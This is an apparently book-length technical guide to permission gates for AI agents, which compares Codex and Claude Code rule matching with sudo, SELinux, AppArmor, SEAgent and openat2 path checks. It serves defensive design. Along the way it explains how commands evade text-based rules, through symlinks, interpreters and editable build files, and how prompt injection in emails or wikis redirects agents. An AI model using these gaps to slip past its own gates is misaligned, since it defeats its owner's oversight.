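Codex often receives the model's command as a request to start a shell and run a script. It splits the script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It then checks each command and applies the strictest result to the whole request.

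If the script contains anything more complex, such as a redirection, a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats the shell and the full script as one unit beginning with `bash`, without trying to interpret the script. Rules that allow `make-label` or forbid `rm`, the command for deleting files, don't match this unit, even if the script contains those commands. Protection then depends on the sandbox and the approval settings. A rule that allowed `bash` would be dangerous because it would cover every such script.

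### How Claude Code matches commands

Claude Code matches rules against the text of a command. `*` stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(make-label *)` allows the label script with any arguments. `Bash(ls *)` covers only `ls`, but `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also covers `lsof`, a different program. Anthropic advises putting the `*` after the word that determines what the program does. For example, `Bash(git log *)` allows only viewing a project's history, while `Bash(git * main)` allows any git command that ends in "main".

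Claude Code interprets more of the shell's language than Codex does:

1. It splits the text at operators such as `&&`, `|` and `;`, and at line breaks.
2. It strips certain wrappers, which are programs that only start another program. For example, `timeout` stops a program after a set time, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`.
3. It compares every part with the deny and ask rules, including parts inside a loop or a substitution. One match is enough to refuse the whole command or ask about it.
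4. It runs the command without asking only if every part matches an allow rule or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls`.
5. It checks the target of a redirection against the rules for files, as if the model had used a file tool.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. It also matches allow rules more narrowly than deny rules. If a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule still matches the rest of the command whatever the variable is, but an allow rule matches only if Claude Code knows the variable to be safe.

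With this design, users get fewer needless questions, but it depends on a larger parser that Anthropic has to keep extending. Claude Code started checking the files that commands take their input from only in version 2.1.257, and the files written by `tee`, which saves a copy of its input, only in version 2.1.269. Codex's simpler analysis is easier to verify, which was Anderson's third requirement for a gate, but it leaves more to the sandbox. The code editor Zed also splits chained commands and checks each part.

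### Two compound commands

Suppose the shop's agent ran on each of these products. In Codex, the owner has the two rules above. The label script has to contact the delivery company, so it must run outside Codex's sandbox, which has no network access by default. In Claude Code, she uses manual mode and has the rule `Bash(make-label *)`.

The harmless command makes a label and lists the labels folder:

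`make-label A-20417 && ls labels`

Codex splits the command into two lists, `["make-label", "A-20417"]` and `["ls", "labels"]`. Each matches an allow rule, so Codex runs the whole command outside the sandbox without asking. Claude Code also runs the command, because the first part matches the owner's rule and the second is read-only.

The mixed command makes the same label and then deletes the case notes:

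`make-label A-20417 && rm -r notes`

`rm -r notes` matches no rule in Codex, so the permission for `make-label` doesn't cover the whole command. With the default approval settings, Codex asks the owner before running it outside the sandbox. Claude Code also asks, because `rm -r notes` is neither on her list nor read-only. If she has forbidden `rm`, both products refuse the whole command, and the model has to request `make-label` again as a separate command.

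A third command, which saves the script's output in a file, shows where the designs differ.

| Command | Codex, outside the sandbox | Claude Code, manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| `make-label A-20417 && ls labels` | allow | allow |
| `make-label A-20417 && rm -r notes` | ask, or refuse if a rule forbids `rm` | ask, or refuse if a rule forbids `rm` |
| `make-label A-20417 > log.txt` | ask, because the redirection prevents splitting | allow the script, then apply the file rules to `log.txt` |

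Codex's default sandbox lets commands change files in the working folder without approval, and its rules cover only commands that leave the sandbox. If the notes are in that folder, a single mistaken `rm -r notes` could delete them. Keeping them where shell commands can't write would prevent this.

### The gap between text and effect

A shell rule matches text, but its author cares about an effect. Let $M$ be the set of commands that match a rule. Let $H_s$ be the set of commands that would cause the harm the author fears if they ran on a computer in state $s$, which includes its files, its variables and the current folder. A deny rule misses the commands in

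$H_s \setminus M$

and an allow rule lets through the harmful commands in

$M \cap H_s$

The owner forbids `rm` to protect the notes. But $M$ contains every use of `rm`, including the harmless removal of an old label, while $H_s$ also contains commands that overwrite the notes or start a script that deletes them. A gate can tell from a command's text whether it is in $M$, but it can't always tell whether it is in $H_s$, because the shell is a full programming language and no program can predict what every other program will do. Chen and Lin tested real denylists for missed commands and found that most left some way to perform the operation they targeted.

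Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on how a command is worded.

It also calls patterns that restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to let a download program contact only GitHub. The same request can be written in several ways that the pattern doesn't match, and a permitted address can redirect the program to another site. Administrators have long had similar trouble with argument patterns in sudo, a program that lets users run selected commands with higher privileges.

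Lists of read-only commands have to address the same gap. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a shell tool that runs read-only commands without approval, denies destructive ones such as `sudo` and `git push`, and requires approval for the rest. Its read-only list includes `git branch`, which normally lists the versions of a project that people are working on but can delete one when given other options. The entry is safe only if the gate also checks the options. Claude Code treats `find`, a program for locating files, as a special case, so a general rule allowing it doesn't approve a search that also deletes the files it finds.

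### General-purpose programs

The gap between what a rule checks and what a command can do is widest for programs that run other programs. An interpreter such as Python runs whatever code it receives. If the owner allows `python` with any arguments, the gate checks only the program's name, and the model can supply code that deletes files, contacts websites or starts other programs. The rule therefore permits almost everything the user's account can do.

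Build tools create the same problem less visibly. A short command such as `npm test` runs whatever commands a project file lists for it, so an agent that can edit the file can change what the command does without changing the command's text. The shop's label script has the same weakness if the agent can overwrite it with `write_file`. Some other programs set up a working environment and then run whatever command follows. For these, Anthropic recommends rules that name both the program and the inner command.

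Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every command outright, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, which Anthropic considers effectively equivalent. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these broad rules, along with those for package managers' run commands, because Anthropic wants its classifier to check the commands that could do the most damage.

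A broad allow rule is even more dangerous in Codex because "allow" lets the program run outside the sandbox. A rule that allows `python`, for example, removes both the approval request and the operating system's sandbox limits.

### Remedies

An exact-match rule allows only one complete command. In Claude Code, any rule without a `*` is an exact-match rule. These rules suit a command that never varies, such as a nightly stock report, but not a label script that takes a new order number each time. They also don't control what the program does when it runs. A narrow prefix rule is a compromise. OpenAI (2026) lets its own engineers' agents run `gh pr view`, `gh pr list`, and three commands for inspecting servers without approval. Each of these rules names an operation as well as a program, so permission to read a proposed code change doesn't include permission to accept it.

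Another remedy is for the gate to refuse any command it can't parse instead of guessing. The less the gate can parse, the more commands it blocks. In Mak and colleagues' tests, 24% to 74% of shell calls contained signs of loops or other control flow. In the document-heavy tasks, most of these signs came from longer programs embedded in the command, so a gate would have to understand a second language as well as the shell's. The gate could instead ask a person about commands it can't parse, which keeps the agent working but protects little if the person approves nearly every request, as Claude Code's users do.

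*CARE* (2026) describes a checker that settles clear cases with fixed rules and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Claude Code's classifier has instructions to judge a command's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to examine the script. Using a model this way narrows the gap between a command's text and its effect, but the decisions are no longer deterministic.

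The harness can also avoid the shell altogether. It can give the operating system a program's name and a list of arguments:

```python
subprocess.run(["make-label", order_id])
```

No shell reads the order number, so `&&` or `>` inside it has no special meaning. The label script could still treat an order number that begins with a hyphen as an option, so the harness should check that the number has the usual form before running the script.

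*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an interface of this kind, in which an agent's code must request permission for a named set of programs before it can start them. In one example, the code requests `pip`, which installs software, and `python`. Passing arguments as a list removes the parsing problem, but it doesn't limit what a general-purpose program does with them.

Dedicated tools can remove both problems. A scoped wrapper called `make_label`, which takes only an order number, would let the owner withdraw `run_command` completely.

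However, agents may do less well without a shell. Mak and colleagues tested models that called separate tools one at a time, wrote programs that could act only through those tools, or had only a shell. They also tested combining the shell with the separate tools or with tools that the model wrote and reused. Neither combination scored detectably better overall than the shell alone, so the table below omits both. It gives average scores, with Claude Opus 4.8 first and GPT-5.5 second, on TheAgentCompany, a set of 174 tasks at a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law.

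| Arrangement | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tools | 44.9% / 45.3% | 41.1% / 39.8% |
| Programs limited to those tools | 52.9% / 45.1% | 40.1% / 37.8% |
| Shell only | 69.4% / 67.1% | 48.5% / 44.6% |

The shell also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than separate tools. Part of its lead may come from the tools chosen for the comparison. The researchers built the 60 tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, and the lead was much smaller on APEX-Agents, where they used the benchmark's own tools. They recommend the shell where an organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programs limited to a fixed set of tools where security rules require an approved list.

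That isolation usually comes from a sandbox, which restricts a command no matter how the model words it. The restrictions still apply if a user approves a command by mistake. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that the sandbox in its VS Code editor restricts even approved commands.

When Claude Code's sandbox is on, sandboxed commands by default run without a prompt, even if the user has a rule to ask before every shell command. A rule to ask about a particular command, such as `git push`, still applies. This arrangement suits a coding agent, which needs a shell and keeps composing new commands. The sandbox limits the damage from unforeseen commands, and a few rules require the user's approval for actions whose importance the operating system can't detect, such as publishing code.

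The shop doesn't need that flexibility. Its owner can replace `run_command` with `make_label`, start the script without a shell, and run it in a sandbox where it can write only to the labels folder. She should store the script outside any folder the agent can change.

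## What sudo, restricted shells and mandatory access control taught

The shop's owner wants to let the agent run one program without giving it all the rights of her own account. Administrators of shared computers have long had the same problem with human users. One of their tools, sudo, checks a command before it starts. Restricted shells remove some of the usual shell features, and mandatory access control checks what a program does while it runs.

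### sudo

On Linux and similar systems, sudo lets a user run chosen commands with the rights of another account, often root, which can do anything on the machine. Its rules are in a file called sudoers. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, the manual for that file, gives the form of an entry as "who where = (as_whom) what". Suppose the shop's harness runs under the account `agent` on a machine called `shop1`, and only the account `labels` can write to the labels folder. The owner could write:

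```
agent shop1 = (labels) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/bin/make-label ^A-[0-9]{5}$
```

This lets `agent`, on `shop1`, run `make-label` as `labels`, provided the only argument is an order number. The part from `^` to `$` is a regular expression, a pattern that the arguments must fit from start to end. `NOPASSWD` stops sudo from prompting for the user's password, which the agent shouldn't have.

Leaving something out of a sudo entry makes it broader. Without the pattern, sudo would accept any arguments, and the script would run as root if `(labels)` were missing. The order of entries also matters, because sudo uses the last match even if an earlier one is more specific.

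The sudoers manual advises care with wildcards in arguments. sudo joins the arguments into one string, and `*` matches spaces, as it does in Claude Code's rules. A rule meant to let operators read one group of log files therefore also lets them name any other file as a second argument. A regular expression can prevent this by excluding spaces. For anything complicated, the manual recommends processing the arguments in a separate script, in effect a scoped wrapper.

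Some administrators grant every command and then subtract the dangerous ones with `!`. The manual calls such restrictions "advisory at best", because the entry identifies a program by its path and the same program can run under another name. By default, sudo passes on only a minimal set of environment variables, the settings a program inherits from whoever starts it. An administrator can instead list variables to remove, but the manual discourages this too, because nobody can block every dangerous one. sudo-rs, a newer version of sudo, doesn't offer that option.

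The most serious limit of sudo is that it checks a command only when it starts. Many editors, mail programs and pagers can start a shell, and avoiding them all is often unworkable, according to the manual. sudo can stop a program from starting others, or check each one it starts against the rules, but neither method works with every program. Even when they work, they don't control what the permitted program itself does, so a shell under these checks can still read or overwrite sensitive files.

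For editing files, sudo has a better option called `sudoedit`, which makes a temporary copy, runs the editor on it with the user's ordinary rights, and then updates the original. The editor never gets the extra rights, so its other features pose much less risk. The shop can apply the same idea through the account named in the entry. A fault in `make-label` can then damage only what `labels` can change, even if the owner wrote the pattern badly.

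An entry can also include a digest, a fingerprint computed from the program's contents. If someone edits the label script, the fingerprint no longer matches and sudo refuses to run it. But the manual warns that a user who can write to the file may be able to replace it after sudo checks it but before it runs, so the owner still has to store the script where the agent can't change it.

### Restricted shells

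A restricted shell is an ordinary shell with some features switched off. According to Bash's *The Restricted Shell*, users in restricted mode can't change folders, type a command name that contains a slash, or change `PATH`, the variable that lists the folders where the shell looks for programs. These limits confine users to the shell's own commands and the programs in folders that the administrator has chosen. Debian's *RBASH(1)* lists further limits, such as on loading commands from files in other folders.

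The chosen folders work as an allowlist of programs, but the shell doesn't control what those programs do. According to Oracle's copy of the manual, the restrictions begin only after the shell has read its startup files, so the user must not be able to edit those files. Bash also turns the restrictions off in any new shell it starts to run a script.

That exception lets an administrator offer a script that does one thing users couldn't do directly, but it also makes the restriction only as strong as the weakest program in the folders. If the shop's agent had a restricted shell with only `make-label` and `ls`, the owner could review both. Adding a general-purpose program such as Python would make the ban on changing folders nearly useless.

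### SELinux and AppArmor

Under ordinary Linux permissions, a file's owner decides who may use it, and a program usually has all the rights of the user who started it. Mandatory access control adds system-wide rules, which the administrator sets and the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces.

In SELinux, every process (a running program) and every resource has a label. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* explains that a label has four fields, but that most rules use only the type field. The kernel denies access unless a rule allows it.

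Suppose the shop's website runs on a web server called Apache. The process has the type `httpd_t`, and the web pages have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. A rule that lets Apache read the pages could be:

```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { getattr open read };
```

As CentOS's guide sets out, a rule names the type of the process, the type of the object, the object's class (here, a file) and the permitted operations. When a visitor requests the home page, the check runs as follows:

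1. Apache asks the kernel to open `/var/www/html/index.html` for reading.
2. The kernel checks the ordinary file permissions. If they forbid the access, it refuses without consulting SELinux, so an SELinux rule can never grant more than they do.
3. It looks up the types of the process and the file.
4. It finds the rule above, which covers both `open` and `read`, and lets Apache read the page.

If a fault makes Apache try to open the file where the shop's database stores its orders, the kernel refuses and logs the attempt. The file has the type `mysqld_db_t`, and no rule lets Apache's type, `httpd_t`, open it. The database program has a different type, which is allowed to open the file.

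Under mandatory access control, the kernel checks each access when the process attempts it, after the shell has rewritten the command. A `cat` command and a Python script that try to read the same file get the same decision if their processes have the same type. The policy can therefore control access to files and network ports regardless of how the command was written, but it can't control refunds, because the kernel can't recognise them.

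AppArmor also makes the process the subject of its rules, but it identifies files by path. An administrator writes a profile for a program, listing what it may do. A simplified profile for the label script might be:

```
profile make-label /usr/local/bin/make-label {
  /srv/shop/orders/* r,
  /srv/shop/labels/* w,
  network inet stream,
}
```

The script may read order files, write labels and contact the delivery company. In normal operation, AppArmor denies everything that the profile doesn't permit, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. The limits apply even to processes running as root, according to AppArmor's technical documentation. But a program without a profile runs with no AppArmor limits, according to the Linux kernel's page on *AppArmor*.

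Paths are easier to read than labels, but one file can have several valid paths, and Red Hat gives that ambiguity as a reason for using labels. But if an administrator moves a web page out of a home folder, the page may keep its old label, and Apache then can't read it. Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* recommends looking for wrong labels before changing any rule.

### Learning modes

Few people can list in advance every file a program needs, so SELinux and AppArmor each have a mode for finding out which files it uses. In SELinux's permissive mode, the kernel logs the accesses that its rules would deny but lets them through. An administrator can apply this mode to one type of process while still enforcing the rules on the rest. audit2allow then turns the log into new rules. AppArmor's equivalent, complain mode, still enforces explicit deny rules. aa-logprof prompts the administrator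 about the logged accesses and adds rules to the profile based on the answers.

One of Red Hat's examples shows how this can go wrong. An administrator sets Apache to listen on port 9876, which has only the general label `port_t`, and SELinux refuses. Turned directly into a rule, the log entry would read:

```
allow httpd_t port_t:tcp_socket name_bind;
```

Apache needed one port, but this rule would open every port with the general label. Red Hat's solution is to label port 9876 as a web port, which needs no new rule. In the tool's manual, *AUDIT2ALLOW(1)*, Srivastava and Walsh (2010) warn against "blindly implementing" its suggestions, which can be broad. They add that a program may work properly without an access it was denied. In that case, the administrator can keep the denial and stop logging it. AppArmor's tool can also widen a profile. Arch Linux's *aa-logprof* explains that when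 an administrator accepts a broad pattern, the tool deletes the narrower entries it covers.

Let $N$ be the accesses a program needs and $L$ the accesses that the learned rules allow. Learning can leave two errors:

$L \setminus N$ (allowed but not needed)

$N \setminus L$ (needed but not allowed)

A log can't reveal either error, because it records what happened and not what should have happened. Suppose the shop's owner runs her gate in a learning mode for a month. The agent issues 300 refunds below €100 and one of €900, which a swindler obtained with a false story. A tool that set the limit from the log would set it at €900. The same log might contain no gift-card refunds, because customers ask for those mainly in January. Red Hat notes that a request for major privileges may be a sign that a program has been compromised, but an administrator in a hurry would approve it along with the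 rest. The owner can still use the log as a list of candidate rules, if she reads each one and keeps her strictest deny rules active during the learning period.

### How far agents resemble users

These lessons apply to agents only as far as agents resemble the users and programs that the older systems were built for. An agent resembles a semi-trusted user, such as an operator with a few sudo rights, because both can misuse legitimate access. The sudo manual's warnings about using wildcards and about subtracting commands from a broad permission therefore apply almost unchanged to pattern rules for agents.

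An agent works faster than an operator, however, and the higher volume undermines the parts of the old systems that need a person's attention, though not the rules themselves. By default, sudo emails the administrator when someone who isn't in the policy tries to use it. That works for a few people who mistype a command, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls for one request could fill the mailbox. The password prompt also assumes that a person is at the keyboard. SELinux can handle the volume because it already checks every file that a busy server opens and stores recent decisions to save time.

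Text can also redirect an agent. An operator doesn't take orders from a log file, so the user named in a sudoers entry is some evidence of a command's purpose. But a customer's email can change what the shop's agent is trying to do while the agent keeps the same account. Mandatory access control copes better because it assumes that an attacker may take control of a process. Red Hat points out that an attacker who takes over Apache gets only the access Apache already had. That may be harmless enough for a web server, but the shop's agent sends emails and pays refunds as part of its ordinary work, so the access it already has may be all an attacker wants.

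The older systems also assume stable jobs. A web server does the same things for years, so Red Hat can ship a policy for it with the operating system. Even then, a new version of a database program may do something that the policy doesn't cover. A coding agent may get a different job every hour. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, state the difficulty formally. Let $T_q$ be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a request $q$. An action $\tau$ exceeds the agent's proper privileges if

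$\tau \notin T_q$

They acknowledge that $T_q$ is often unknown in advance. The shop's owner can approximate it for the label script because the script has only one job. For a coding agent, an administrator can set limits that apply to every task, such as which folders the agent may change, but can't write a new profile for each request.

### Mandatory access control for agents

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a framework that borrows from SELinux but also accounts for what an agent has read. A person or a language model labels every tool. Three labels record whether the tool acts on local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Two more record whether the tool's results are personal and whether they are trusted or "unfiltered". Databases and other agents get simpler labels.

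While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases. Each rule describes a path through the graph and says whether to allow, deny or ask. The main rule against prompt injection, slightly shortened, is:

```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.object=="EXTERNAL" AND A.integrity=="UNFILTERED"
     AND (B.action=="WRITE" OR B.action=="EXECUTE")
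     AND B.sensitivity!="LOW"
```

In SEAgent, an agent that has read unfiltered material from outside can no longer use a tool that changes something important. The graph and the agent's context reset with each request, so an old web search doesn't block an unrelated task. If the agent needs earlier material, a language model selects it from a record, and SEAgent restores its links in the graph.

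Unlike SELinux, SEAgent allows a call if no rule matches. It also tries the most specific rules first and stops at the first match. When it asks the user about a call, the user can answer "always allow this pattern", which creates a very specific rule that takes priority from then on. A single hasty click can therefore create a permanent exception, as in a learning mode.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another set of test attacks, SEAgent also stopped every attack, including those that placed instructions in a database the agent searched. Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks, to measure SEAgent's effect on ordinary work. The table compares an unprotected agent, SEAgent without its memory component, and IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another.

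| Tools needed | Correct, unprotected | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | Harmless tasks SEAgent blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

In a separate test with the memory component, SEAgent scored 68.3% overall, against 73.0% for the unprotected agent. On tasks that needed two tools, the score fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

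The zeros show that the rules work when the labels are right and the attacks follow the paths the rules describe. But labels can be wrong. A language model and human annotators agreed closely on most labels for InjecAgent's 80 tools. They agreed least on sensitivity, where the model rated a tool for opening web pages as less dangerous than the annotators did. SEAgent also assumes that an agent oversteps only when outside input prompts it to. If the agent misread trusted data and refunded the wrong order, the call would match none of the rules in the test and would go through.

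Both false alarms occurred after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would end the false alarms, but it would also remove the protection against instructions hidden in Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

The shop would have this problem with every customer. If the agent reads its email through a tool, each message is external and unfiltered, so the rule above would block every refund that followed one. Another of SEAgent's rules forbids sending email after reading highly sensitive personal data, which could stop the agent from answering a customer whose order it had just looked up. If the owner labelled customers' emails as trusted, the refunds would go through, including any requested by swindlers. The agent's job is to act on strangers' messages,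 so the shop can't use the source of a request to decide whether to pay a refund.

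## Rules for file paths

The shop's agent saves its case notes with `write_file`, and the owner wants to restrict that tool to the folder `/srv/shop/notes`. Her rule names a path, which is text that gives a file's location. But she wants to protect the files themselves, such as the returns policy, and one file can have many paths. A gate that compares the text of a proposed path with her rule can therefore decide wrongly, even if she wrote exactly the rule she intended.

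### What canonicalization has to settle

Canonicalization turns the many ways of writing a name into one standard form before the check. Relative segments are the easiest part of a file path to standardize. A path that doesn't begin with `/` starts at the current folder, and two dots mean "the folder above". If the current folder is `/srv/shop`, then `notes/0193.txt` and `labels/../notes/0193.txt` normally refer to the same file.

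A symbolic link is a file that contains another path. When a program opens the link, the kernel follows that path, so a link in the notes folder can lead anywhere on the computer. The gate can't tell from the text of a path whether it includes a link, so it has to check the disk.

A hard link is harder to detect than a symbolic link. It is a second entry for the same file, possibly in a different folder. Neither entry points to the other, so following symbolic links doesn't reveal it. A gate can compare the numbers the file system uses to identify files, or refuse to write to any file that has more than one entry.

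Whether letter case matters in a path depends on the file system. On most Windows and Mac computers `Notes` and `notes` are the same folder, while on Linux they are usually two. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and some file systems treat both as the same name. If the gate distinguishes two spellings that the file system treats as the same, a deny rule for one won't block the other. Windows also gives some folders a second, shortened name. Claude Code has a check that stops commands from deleting the user's home folder, but it didn't cover that folder's shortened name until version 2.1.292.

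An administrator can also mount a folder in a second place, so the same files appear under both paths without any link between them. A file that doesn't exist yet has no location to look up, so for a new note, the gate has to resolve the folder that will contain it and then add the file's name.

### One path, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes to write to `notes/today/../0193.txt`, where `today` is a symbolic link to `/srv/shop/archive/december`. The kernel resolves the path from left to right:

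1. It starts in the current folder, `/srv/shop`.
2. It enters `/srv/shop/notes`.
3. It finds that `today` is a link and continues in `/srv/shop/archive/december`.
4. The two dots take it to the folder above, which is now `/srv/shop/archive`.
5. It opens or creates `/srv/shop/archive/0193.txt`, which is outside the permitted folder.

A reader would probably cancel `today` against the two dots and expect the file to be in `notes`. Many path-cleanup functions do the same because they edit the text without checking the disk.

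The table compares three checks for the owner's rule. The prefix check tests only whether the path begins with the characters `/srv/shop/notes`. The cleaned-text check puts the current folder in front of relative paths, resolves any `.` and `..` segments, and then compares whole folder names. The resolved-path check also follows symbolic links. Wrong decisions are in bold.

| Proposed path | Prefix | Cleaned text | Resolved path |
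|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/shop/notes/0193.txt` | allow | allow | allow |
| `notes/0193.txt` | **refuse** | allow | allow |
| `/srv/shop/notes-2025/0193.txt` | **allow** | refuse | refuse |
| `/srv/shop/notes/../policy.txt` | **allow** | refuse | refuse |
| `/srv/shop/notes/today/../0193.txt` | **allow** | **allow** | refuse |
| `/srv/shop/notes/copy.txt`, a hard link to the returns policy | **allow** | **allow** | **allow** |

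Errors in prefix matching and link handling in the reference MCP server for files could give access to unintended files until a fix in July 2025, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025).

### The gap between check and use

A correctly resolved path can go out of date, because the file system may change after the check. Let $F(p, s)$ be the file that path $p$ leads to when the file system is in state $s$, and let $W$ be the set of files that the agent may write. The gate checks the path in state $s_1$, and the tool writes in a later state $s_2$. The gate has established that

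$F(p, s_1) \in W$

but the owner needs

$F(p, s_2) \in W$

If a nightly job changes the `today` link at midnight, and the gate checks a path just before then but the tool writes just after, the note goes into a folder that the gate never examined. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Refunds have the same problem when two checks read the payment record before either payment goes through. Human approval lengthens the gap between the check and the write, since a path can change during the minutes the owner takes to answer.

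*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the documentation for a Linux security feature, warns that programs outside the kernel risk such races when they enforce limits on the kernel's resources. These programs' model of the operating system's behaviour may also be wrong, as in the cleaned-text check.

When one of its file tools opens an approved file, Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved. If Claude Code can't work out where a path leads, for example because links form a loop, the tools for reading and editing files refuse the operation.

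### Letting the kernel refuse

A better solution is to make the check part of opening the file. The program opens the trusted folder once and keeps a handle to it, which is a reference that stays with that folder even if someone renames it. It then asks the kernel to open the note relative to the handle and to refuse any path that leads out of the folder. Linux has offered this since version 5.6 through a system call named `openat2`. In the C language, the core of the shop's `write_file` tool could be:

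```c
int notes = open("/srv/shop/notes", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY);

struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_WRONLY | O_CREAT,
    .mode    = 0600,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH
};

int note = syscall(SYS_openat2, notes, "0193.txt", &how, sizeof(how));
```

Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* explains that `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any step of the resolution leaves the folder. The flag also rejects absolute paths and symbolic links to absolute paths, so the kernel would reject `today/../0193.txt` at the link. If the kernel can't confirm that a `..` stayed inside the folder, perhaps because another program was moving folders, it returns a separate error and the calling program may retry. Once the call succeeds, the tool writes through the new handle, so a later change to the path doesn't redirect the note.

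Other options refuse every symbolic link or any step into a mounted folder. The Linux man-pages advise against using these options indiscriminately, because links and mounts are common on ordinary systems. The notes folder needs neither, so the owner could safely refuse both. None of the options detects a hard link, because a hard link is an ordinary entry in the folder.

Even kernel developers find such checks difficult to write. The FreeBSD operating system had a similar option before Linux did, but a bug made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD later replaced it with one modelled on Linux's.

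`openat2` protects only programs that use it. The label script opens files in its own way, so it needs a limit that covers everything it does. With Landlock, a process can restrict itself without an administrator's help. It lists the kinds of access to control, such as reading and writing, and the folders where it still needs them. The kernel then denies those kinds of access everywhere else. Every program that the process starts inherits these limits and can add more, but can't remove any.

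Landlock attaches each rule to a folder that the process has opened, rather than to the text of a path. A rule therefore still applies if the same folder appears in a second place through the kind of mount described above. It doesn't carry over to an overlay mount, which merges several folders into one.

Landlock also limits new hard links. By default, a restricted process can't link or move a file from one folder to another. Even where a rule allows this, Landlock blocks any link or move that would give the process more access to the file. So a process that can read the returns policy but not change it can't give the policy a second name in the notes folder and edit it there. A hard link made before the restrictions began would still work.

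The limits don't affect files that the process had already opened, and older kernels support fewer limits. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever limits the kernel supports. This protects more people than refusing to run, but the same program may have weaker limits on an older kernel.

### Path rules in Claude Code and Codex

When a path goes through a symbolic link, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. For example, an agent that may read the notes folder but not the folder with login keys can't use a link in the first to read the second. The tools for editing and writing also refuse a path that is itself a link and direct the model to the target. A write can still pass through a linked folder higher up the path. If the link leads outside the working folder, Claude Code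 doesn't approve the write automatically, even in the mode that accepts file edits.

Anthropic explains that when a path in a Claude Code rule begins with a single slash, it starts at a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. In a shell, the same path would start at the top of the disk. A deny rule for `/secrets/**` in a user's personal settings therefore protects a folder inside `~/.claude`, not the project's own `secrets` folder. A rule such as `Write(docs/**)` has no effect on edits, because Claude Code checks edits only against `Edit` rules.

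Claude Code has to check where a command redirects its output before the shell resolves the file path, so it asks for approval if the path begins with `~` or contains a wildcard. It also asks when the command changes folders first and Claude Code can't determine which folder the path is relative to.

The file rules miss scripts that open files themselves and searches of a whole folder that don't name the protected file. If the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths from its permission rules to the sandbox's limits, so the operating system enforces them on scripts too.

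The file rules don't cover the shop's `write_file` either, because it runs on an MCP server and isn't a built-in tool. Claude Code skips MCP tool rules with conditions in parentheses when they're in a settings file, so the owner can't restrict the tool's paths there. Her developer has to build the check into the tool, for example with `openat2`.

In Codex, the operating system enforces path rules on commands. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents a feature still in beta, describes three levels of access: `read`, `write` and `deny`. If several rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`. Otherwise the rule for the more specific path applies, so a user can deny the whole documents folder and reopen one folder within it. In Claude Code, deny rules always take precedence, so an exception can't reopen part of a blocked folder. Codex's method is more convenient,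 but anyone reading the rules has to check for narrower ones before trusting a broad denial.

Codex also accepts patterns, such as one that blocks access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. On Linux and Windows, it searches for matching files before the sandbox starts and blocks the ones it finds. It may miss a file added later, so an exact path is safer for a secret that is always stored in the same place.

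The owner should test such limits before relying on them. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reports that in April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on a computer no matter how Codex was configured, even though the documentation described read limits. That may have changed, but anyone can check by putting a harmless file in a denied folder and telling the agent to read it.

### Read limits and write limits

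A read limit protects secrecy, and a write limit protects integrity, which means that files stay as their owner left them. The shop's files need different combinations:

| File | Read | Write | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | yes | no | A false policy would affect every later answer |
| Case notes | yes | yes | The agent keeps its records there |
| Payment password | no | no | Anyone who learns it can pay out money |
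| Gate's rules | harmless | no | Whoever edits them controls the gate |

The owner can restore a damaged file from a copy if she notices the damage, but she cannot undo the leak of a secret. Coding agents still tend to restrict writing more than reading, as Claude Code's sandbox does by default, because a programmer's tools need to read files from all over the computer. The shop's agent needs only a few documents, so its owner can use an allowlist for reading too.

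Limits on reading and writing each involve several permissions. Landlock treats overwriting, emptying, deleting and renaming a file separately. A process without the right to write to a file may still be able to empty it, so Salaün strongly recommends granting or withholding those two rights together. Landlock can't yet stop a process from reading a file's size and dates. If a file's existence is secret, the owner has to keep it off the agent's computer.

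In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a file also stops the main editing tools from changing it, but does not stop the tool that edits notebooks (documents that mix text and code). Anthropic therefore advises adding an `Edit` deny rule for any path that no tool should change.

### Files that act later

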